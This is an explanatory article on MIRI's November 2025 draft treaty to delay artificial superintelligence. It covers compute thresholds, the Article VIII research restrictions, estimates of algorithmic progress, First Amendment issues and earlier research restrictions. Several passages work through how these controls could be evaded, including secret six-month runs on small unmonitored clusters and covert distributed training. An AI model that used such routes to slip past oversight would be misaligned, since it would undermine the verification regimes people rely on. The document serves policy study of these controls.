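# Restricting dangerous AI research, as well as computing power, in international agreements

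## What would the proposed agreement restrict?

An international agreement to restrict AI research would require states to supervise or forbid some scientific and engineering work because it could lead to artificial intelligence (AI) too powerful for people to control. The idea grew out of treaty proposals that limit only computing power, which developers need in enormous quantities to build the strongest systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a complete draft that limits both. Its four authors work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They want to postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to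 build it safely. They think this could take decades, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Why treaty proposals began with chips

A modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. Developers set the parameters by running a program that feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. This process is called a training run. The first and usually longest run, on a broad body of data, is called pre-training. Later runs that refine the model for conversation, coding or some other use are called post-training. Running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, is called inference.

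A model's capability depends on computation, data, and algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the method of training it. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. A developer with a better algorithm or better data can match an existing model with less computation, or surpass it with the same amount. The case for restricting research begins with the fact that a treaty capping only computation would leave developers free to improve the other two inputs. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

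Computing power is nonetheless by far the easiest of the three to police. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives four reasons: inspectors can detect large numbers of chips, advanced training needs many of them, chips are easy to count, and few firms make them. Chip production has bottlenecks that ideas lack. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the process requires.

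Most treaty proposals have followed this logic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and ends by proposing its own treaty, based on a compute threshold. Some drafters did notice the gap. For example, a treaty text on the Effective Altruism Forum, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines the term "algorithmic improvement".

### From an "Off Switch" to a draft treaty

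MIRI was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 it began to shift towards policy and public communication. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Research* page describes research on technical questions about governance, such as how one state could verify that another is keeping an AI agreement.

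In their May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: a race led by a US national project, light regulation of private companies, a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and "Off Switch and Halt", which they favoured. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work on demand, and the Halt is a global moratorium on frontier development. Most of their detailed questions about control concern chips, and only two short passages cover research. They suggest that governments and developers may have to restrict the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets. They also ask what could discourage work on better algorithms, list legal rules, funding and changed social norms as candidates, and note that very little work exists on means of control other than computing power.

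Two months later Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 interventions in six groups. They begin with locating chips, controlling chip manufacture and monitoring how owners use computing power. Then come ways of watching developers without looking at their chips (audits, whistleblowers, espionage) and measures to stop powerful models and secrets from spreading. Research is the last group and the smallest, with four entries:

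- track the location and affiliation of key researchers
- define and ban particular lines of algorithmic research
- monitor researchers' computers and activities
- write a prohibition on accelerating AI research into the specifications that govern how AI models behave.

They rated the technology for the first and last as ready, and thought the other two would take significant effort. They wrote that limits on research "may also be necessary", depending on how far AI had advanced. They judged that a moratorium on making new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research.

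By the autumn, proposals no longer included this condition. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a treaty that would ban large-scale training and restrict research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI then published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its companion website has a full treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which includes an article on restricted research. In the November draft, which reworks that text, Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but say they are necessary.

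### The limits on computing power

The November draft defines ASI for legal purposes as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that in advance, so the working rules use quantities that inspectors can measure:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) are illegal.
- Post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP are illegal. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so people could go on using existing models but could not substantially rebuild them.
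- Runs above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and within the legal limits need prior approval. The state concerned reports the run and gives inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must stand in a declared facility that is open to inspection.

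The cluster limit follows from the training limits. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at standard 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision the rate doubles, so 16 chips doing useful work half the time perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would pass the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the prohibition begins. An unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily, but using one for a prohibited training run would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

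By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the proposed training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below existing practice because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for algorithms that improve despite the ban. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

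### Article VIII, step by step

The research rules are in Article VIII. It opens with a general test: the agreement restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". Under that test it names four kinds of Restricted Research:

1. **Training methods.** Improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed.
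2. **Decentralised training.** Methods that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, for example by spreading the work over many small clusters, and methods designed to evade the FLOP limits.
3. **Chip fabrication.** Advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components.
4. **Chip design.** AI chips that perform better or use less energy.

The proposed ban covers some hardware research as well as algorithms, to protect verification. Inspectors can track chips because so few plants can make them, and a new way to make chips would weaken that advantage. Inspectors can also find data centres partly by their electricity use, which would be harder if chips were more efficient.

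The list is also open-ended, since the article introduces it with "includes". It extends beyond machine learning, the approach behind all current leading models, to any other route that might lead to ASI. The article's notes list brain-inspired AI and older rule-based methods as possible routes.

The proposed agreement would exempt work on specific applications as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The article describes such work as "permitted and encouraged", including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

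Research that falls within the restrictions goes to the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, where every member state has a representative. The division puts each activity into one of two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but the state where it takes place must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned Research must stop. The article gives no criteria for choosing between the classes, so officials would have to make this important decision themselves.

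Besides banning certain research, the proposed agreement would forbid states to assist, encourage or share Banned Research. This covers funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaborations. A lecture or a conference paper could therefore breach the agreement, just as an experiment could. The list is broad so that it covers cases such as a company in one country employing someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for its own part.

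The boundary of Restricted Research is meant to change as the field does. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, oversees the Coalition Technical Body. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the agency's decisions. If delay would pose a security risk, the agency's Director-General can change the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

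The procedure for non-urgent changes is less clear. Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, but Article III does not include Article VIII in its list of articles to which the agency can propose changes. The book's text does include it, so the omission is probably a mistake.

### The book's broader version

The treaty text that accompanied the book has an Article VIII with the same structure and a much wider reach.

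| | Treaty text from If Anyone Builds It | November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability, or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Only "significant" gains towards superintelligence or "dramatic" savings in computation |
| Decentralised training | All distributed methods, and any method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits |
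| AI other than machine learning | Restricted as a whole category | Restricted if it would materially advance towards ASI |
| Chip fabrication and design | Restricted | Restricted, in the same words |
| Application-specific work | No exemption in Article VIII | Permitted and encouraged |
| Executive Council | 15 members, mostly majority votes | United States and China at first, by consensus |
| List of approved training methods | None | Required for runs above 10^22 FLOP |

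The largest change is in the first row. The book's version relies on a defined term, "methods used to create frontier models", which covers model architectures, data curation, training algorithms and much else. Research that improved any of these, however slightly, would count as Restricted Research. The November draft keeps the definition but no longer uses it in Article VIII, which instead narrows the restriction with the words "significantly" and "dramatically". The draft's notes still call for a ban on any research that could make training more efficient, which is close to the book's position, so an official who relied on them would restrict far more than the article does.

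The last row of the table shows a rule that is stricter in the November draft than in the book's text. A training run above the Monitored Threshold may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body keeps. Under the book's text, a developer who reported such a run could treat thirty days without a reply as approval. Under the November draft, inspectors check the training code against the Whitelist before the run starts. The newer text therefore gives researchers more freedom to look for modest improvements but less freedom to use what they find. The Whitelist also helps detect restricted research, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would suggest that someone had been doing it.

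### Three cases

A hospital group training a model to find tumours in scans would be doing application-specific research, which is exempt from the research restrictions. Below 10^22 FLOP, the group could train the model without telling anyone. Above that, it would need approval and would have to use whitelisted methods, though the agency could give medical projects a presumption of approval or permission to exceed the Strict Threshold. If the group invented a new general-purpose training method, the ordinary test would apply to that method.

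A more efficient optimiser is harder to classify. The optimiser is the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the parameters at each step, and a better one can shorten training for almost any model. The book's text would restrict it, because the definition names optimisers and covers any gain in efficiency. Under the November draft, whether it is restricted depends on the size of the gain. A 5 percent gain is presumably not "dramatic" and a tenfold gain presumably is, but the article gives no figure, so the Research Controls division would have to decide the cases in between. If the division put the optimiser in the Banned class, the inventors could not publish or teach it. Even if the division found the work unrestricted, nobody could use the optimiser in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the agency added it to the Whitelist.

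The new chip design is the simplest of the three. A faster or more economical AI chip is Restricted Research under both texts, whatever its intended use. The designer of a chip with a very small improvement might appeal to the general test at the start of the article, but the entry on chip design does not include the word "significantly". Some consumer products could also be covered, because the definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. The division would again decide whether the project could continue under supervision or would have to stop.

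### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government had adopted anything like this by the end of November 2026. On 9 November the French presidency released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil-society organisations, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

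Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He repeated the appeal to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. These proposals fall well short of a ban on training or research. Participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, to give more countries access to computing power. MIRI's draft would allow such pools but require inspection of any with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

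The draft needs the consent of the United States, where the most recent step was an agreement that President Trump and a group of technology executives reached in September. That agreement relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). MIRI does not expect governments to move directly from there to the full draft. It suggests that the United States and China first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts to track its own chips and AI research.

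## Why would limits on computing power not be enough?

A limit on computing power works only as long as dangerous capabilities take a lot of computing power to train. Scher and colleagues argue that continued research could greatly reduce the amount needed in three ways. Training methods could keep improving at their historical pace until a run that now needs a data centre fits on a few chips. A single discovery could bring several years of improvement at once. Or someone could succeed with an approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that needs far fewer chips.

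### How fast the limits would erode

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that costs 10^24 FLOP today then costs 10^24/r^t after t years. The Strict Threshold (10^24 FLOP) is 100 times the Monitored Threshold (10^22 FLOP), so a capability falls from one to the other in

t = ln 100 / ln r years.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a training run. If the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring, 16 H100s, could then finish in about a week a run that would now take two years. If the amount falls by a factor of 60 each year, a figure MIRI published a month after the draft, the same reduction will take about 1.1 years.

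Someone willing to break the rules would not have to wait that long. Sixteen H100s running secretly for six months perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of the Strict Threshold. They could reproduce the capability once the computation it requires had fallen fourfold, which takes 15 months if the requirement falls threefold each year (r = 3) and four months if it falls sixtyfold (r = 60).

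A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not dangerous today. The worry is about capabilities beyond those of any existing model. If training a model with one of these capabilities would require 10^26 FLOP with current methods, then by the same formula, at r = 3, the requirement would fall to the Strict Threshold in 4.2 years and come within reach of an unmonitored cluster 4.2 years later.

### Where the rates come from

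The factor of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from an established formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues added time to the formula by letting the effective values of N and D grow exponentially from year to year, then fitted it to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. They estimated an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period.

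Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other researchers' estimate of about threefold, based on falling prices. But all these numbers depend on limited data and debatable statistics. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

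Ho and colleagues also covered only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from MIRI, covers newer models and includes the effects of post-training. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each of 13 score levels, the author fitted a line to the models that had reached the level with less computation than any before them, to estimate how fast the minimum computation needed was falling. The median across levels was a fall by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward levels with better data was 57, which the author rounded to 60.

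These results are fragile. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and one mistaken estimate of a model's training computation can set the trend for a whole level. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less computation, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, both widely thought inefficient, were inflating the result. When the author removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the estimates too high, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and newer models do more computation when they answer. The two agreed that three times a year was too low for this kind of progress. The author's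 overall judgement was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Origin of the figure | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Time until a secret six-month run on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of MIRI's range | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 15 months |
| 20 times | MIRI's overall judgement | 1.5 years | 6 months |
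| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 years | 4 months |
| 200 times | High end of MIRI's range | 10 months | 3 months |

The faster rates in the table describe catch-up algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers know that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). A halt would leave today's models available for distillation, so catch-up could continue, but mostly towards capability levels that already exist. To reach a new and dangerous level on a small cluster, someone would have to advance the frontier under the cap, and nobody has measured how fast that would go. The 60-fold rate is therefore good evidence that existing capabilities will spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence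 would soon require little computing power.

### Jumps and other routes

Efficiency can also improve suddenly rather than at the average rate. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. A comparable discovery during a halt would be harder to manage than gradual progress, because officials would have time to respond if limits weakened by a factor of three each year.

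A more recent case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models gave the same benefit as using ten times more pre-training computation, though they need much more computation to run. A cap on training would not limit this extra computation, because it is used during inference.

The argument about other paradigms has the least evidence. Scher and colleagues think alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less computation, but they name no promising candidate and give no probability. If they are right, a cap on chips would offer almost no protection, even if governments enforced it strictly.

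### OpenAI's accelerating loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published data that seem to show progress speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code after pre-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 of the models for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

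This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. Cotra and colleagues plotted loss against release date, so some of the improvement may come from OpenAI using more computation or better data. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's chart fits this account. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The same post notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into units.

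Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Broader indices of capability show no break in trend in 2026, according to a METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

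The data are still relevant to a treaty, even if gw is right. In gw's account, research continued while training did not scale up, and the benefits of that research arrived all at once when OpenAI could scale up again. A treaty that stopped large training runs but not research would deliberately create the same situation for much longer. Any state that later broke the treaty could use everything researchers had learned since the treaty began.

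### Would a cap slow research as well?

The best reply to MIRI is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require chips. A cap on computing power might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that is expected to undermine it. In a forum discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most of the famous innovations would never have happened if computation had not become cheaper, because researchers reached them through trial and error that their papers leave out.

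*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many past innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, listed 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and recorded the capacity of the hardware. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, half the size of the cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take many chips.

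The experiments that produced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips of the time. That is 1/250 of the Monitored Threshold, and sixteen H100s could repeat them in under an hour.

Barnett's method could underestimate or overestimate how much a cap would slow research. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the computation used to check that a method still helps at large scale. The count also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, so a cap could have slowed research more than the count suggests. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that take less computation to test. The computation behind a typical innovation has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, Barnett calculates that the median innovation among those needing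 substantial computation will require 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Caps at that level might then slow progress noticeably.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the reply stronger support in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed without it. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 combined. Even with a generous allowance for methods they could not test, the total at small scale was less than 100, far short of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

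Most of the difference, they argue, comes from methods whose advantage grows with scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for balancing model size against data gives another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If future improvements are similar, a limit on computation would make them less valuable and harder to find, since a method that matters at large scale may show little benefit in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers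 an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough computing power to exploit them.

This is a problem for the arithmetic above, which assumes that r is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, total progress over about a decade may have been only a factor of 20, or a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are extrapolations. Their estimates also end before reasoning models and the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

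The 2023 training runs in the calculation used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the Monitored Threshold and far below the Strict Threshold. A treaty with MIRI's thresholds but no research rules would leave scientists free to work at the scale where those large gains appear. It would mainly prevent gains that need larger runs.

Small-scale progress may also be faster than Gundlach and colleagues suggest, if better data count as part of it. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. Together, they made it about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of data may help large models less, and that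 new designs mainly helped by making larger amounts of computation usable at all. Still, a research ban that covered model design but not data would have missed most of the gain they measured.

A cap on computing power would probably slow research, but nobody can estimate well by how much. Even a large slowdown might not be enough for MIRI, which wants a halt that could last for decades. At the historical rate of progress, a capability takes 4.2 years to fall from the Strict Threshold to the Monitored Threshold. If a cap halved that rate, it would take 8.4 years, and if progress slowed to 1.3 times a year, it would take about 17. These delays would be very valuable for a pause of five or ten years, and a short pause might not need research restrictions at all.

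### Lowering the limits every year

Governments could instead leave research unrestricted and lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. In principle this would hold capabilities steady, and it need not hurt developers of medical or industrial models much, because the same improvements would reduce the computing power they need. But the agency in charge would have to know the current rate of progress. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of a hundred, and a company or state that made a secret discovery would have a strong incentive to hide it. A fixed schedule for lowering the thresholds would also fail after a sudden advance like the transformer.

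Limits based on loss would avoid some of this guesswork, since they would account for better algorithms as well as more chips. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common loss limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Companies held back on pre-training could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because they can count chips without access to a company's software but need access to a model to measure its loss.

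The hardest problem is the number of computers that would come under inspection. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI fell threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one during the third. If it fell 60-fold each year, the limit would reach about one chip in eight months. Eventually the agency would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway. They would rather restrict the work of the people with the skills to advance frontier AI, whom they number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The limit on cluster size also relies on developers being unable to combine many small clusters in secret. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published work on whether such covert distributed training could undermine a pause.

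## Can research be restricted without stifling science and safety work?

Scher and colleagues hope a research ban would do almost no damage outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. The damage would depend on where officials draw the boundary, and MIRI has not yet said where that should be.

### Who decides what is dangerous?

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader welcomed the attempt to restrict research but gave an unflattering summary of Article VIII, in which the treaty sets up a committee to decide what counts as research towards general AI and then bans it. The reader worried that the committee would face heavy pressure to permit more, and could easily pretend to have drawn a good line when it had not. Scher replied that the team did not have good answers about the details and that he might make them his next big project. The question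 of what to ban was still open in June 2026, when *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogued ways of checking compliance but set that question aside.

The boundary is hard to draw because the same training method often works on tumour scans, protein sequences and web pages. The inventors of the transformer presented it as a method for machine translation, which looks like a specific application. Researchers have since used it to predict protein shapes, read medical images and build chatbots.

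Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions, but it also made language models much more useful as products. Article VIII exempts application-specific work only if it does not advance general abilities, and it may be unclear at the start of a project whether it will.

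The reader suggested several tests, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. One would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as driving a car. The transformer would have passed, with translation as its task. Another would ban any system that still works well after other researchers copy it into a different field. This would have banned the transformer, but only after someone had copied it, and would also ban many methods that are useful in medicine. A third would require researchers to remove the specialist knowledge from their system and show that it then fails. This would favour systems built around chemistry or anatomy, which have often performed worse than general methods trained on more data.

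Scher's 2026 paper mentions some limits that are easier to measure. An agreement could require that code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, or that the model score below some level on tests of AI research skill. It could also limit the use of AI-generated data or the subjects the data cover. These rules would constrain models, so someone could still publish a better optimiser without breaking them. Scher also concedes that testers cannot yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

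Scher also considers review before the work begins. Researchers in risky areas would register their plans with the authorities, as American scientists submit human-subject studies to ethics boards and drug companies submit clinical trials to the Food and Drug Administration. Scher expects automation to make this much faster than those procedures. Review would mainly stop people from doing restricted research by accident. Reviewers would still have to predict where a line of work will lead, which he calls inherently difficult.

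The draft leaves the decision to a committee, following the precedent of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose officials decide everyday questions about which nuclear information is secret. But those officials work from a statute that lists the subjects covered: the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and its use in generating power. Article VIII restricts research based on whether it would materially advance toward ASI, and experts disagree about what would. Researchers who faced penalties for crossing such an unclear line would probably also avoid permitted work close to it.

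### Free speech and "born secret" research

The draft cannot work without the United States, where the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat restrictions on AI models and research. They think such restrictions are sound policy but expect that a ban on publishing research would be hard to defend in court.

Their analysis treats algorithms differently from weights, which are the parameters of a finished model. People write algorithms in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, so courts would probably regard them as speech. Weights serve as instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one, so the First Amendment probably does not protect them. A government could therefore stop a company from releasing a model more easily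 than it could stop a researcher from explaining how to train one, and Article VIII would require the latter.

The main precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper. The government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with Bernstein that his source code was speech. The Ninth Circuit appeals court also sided with him in 1999, but did not extend the protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which Mark and Scher compare to model weights. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the case never reached the Supreme Court, so other courts need not follow the ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects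 source code, but that courts should also consider what the code can do.

A law that classified AI research and blocked its publication would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. Mark and Scher use the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that test, the damage must be "direct, immediate, and irreparable". A paper on a better optimiser would be one step among many towards a danger that might be years away. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech over a speculative risk, even an existential one.

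Nuclear weapons provide the closest comparison. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and in *United States v. The Progressive* a federal district court in Wisconsin blocked the article. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter on the same subject, and no higher court ruled on it. The case shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint on scientific information when the danger is grave enough. However, the case concerned a weapon that already existed, and the restraint became useless once someone else published.

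Licensing would be easier to defend. Courts can accept a licensing scheme that affects speech if it has clear standards and prompt decisions, allows appeals to a judge, and makes the government justify each refusal. Courts may also accept restrictions when the danger is less certain. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. The draft's system for approving training runs resembles licensing, so it might survive in court even if the ban on publication did not. Article VIII has no clear standard for separating Controlled from Banned Research, and American law would have to supply one.

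Governments could also decline to fund dangerous research. The notes to Article VIII suggest starting with the publication and funding of research, and withholding funding for an experiment does not forbid anyone to describe it. But private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so this would have much less effect than it has in biology.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

Past attempts to restrict research differed in how easily people could reach the same result another way, how easily officials could recognise dangerous work, and whether the work needed conspicuous facilities.

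| Research | Other routes to the result | Recognising dangerous work | Facilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few; one design or measurement can save years | Fairly easy | Reactors and enrichment plants | Nine states have the bomb, but no known non-state group does |
| Encryption | Many | Easy | An ordinary computer | The US dropped most controls by 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Few at the time | Fairly easy for named experiments | Biology laboratories | Voluntary pause in 1974, guidelines in 1975 |
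| Gain-of-function (making viruses more transmissible or harmful) | Some, such as studying natural strains | Easy for named viruses, harder at the margins | High-containment laboratories | Voluntary pause from 2012 to 2013; US funding pause from 2014 to 2017 |
| AI training methods | Many | Hard | A few chips to test many ideas, data centres to use them at scale | No restriction yet |

The best case for secrecy comes from 1940, before governments imposed it. Physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the American result may have delayed them by years. AI research probably has few secrets of this kind, because developers have dozens of ways to make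 training more efficient, and a researcher who lacks one can try another.

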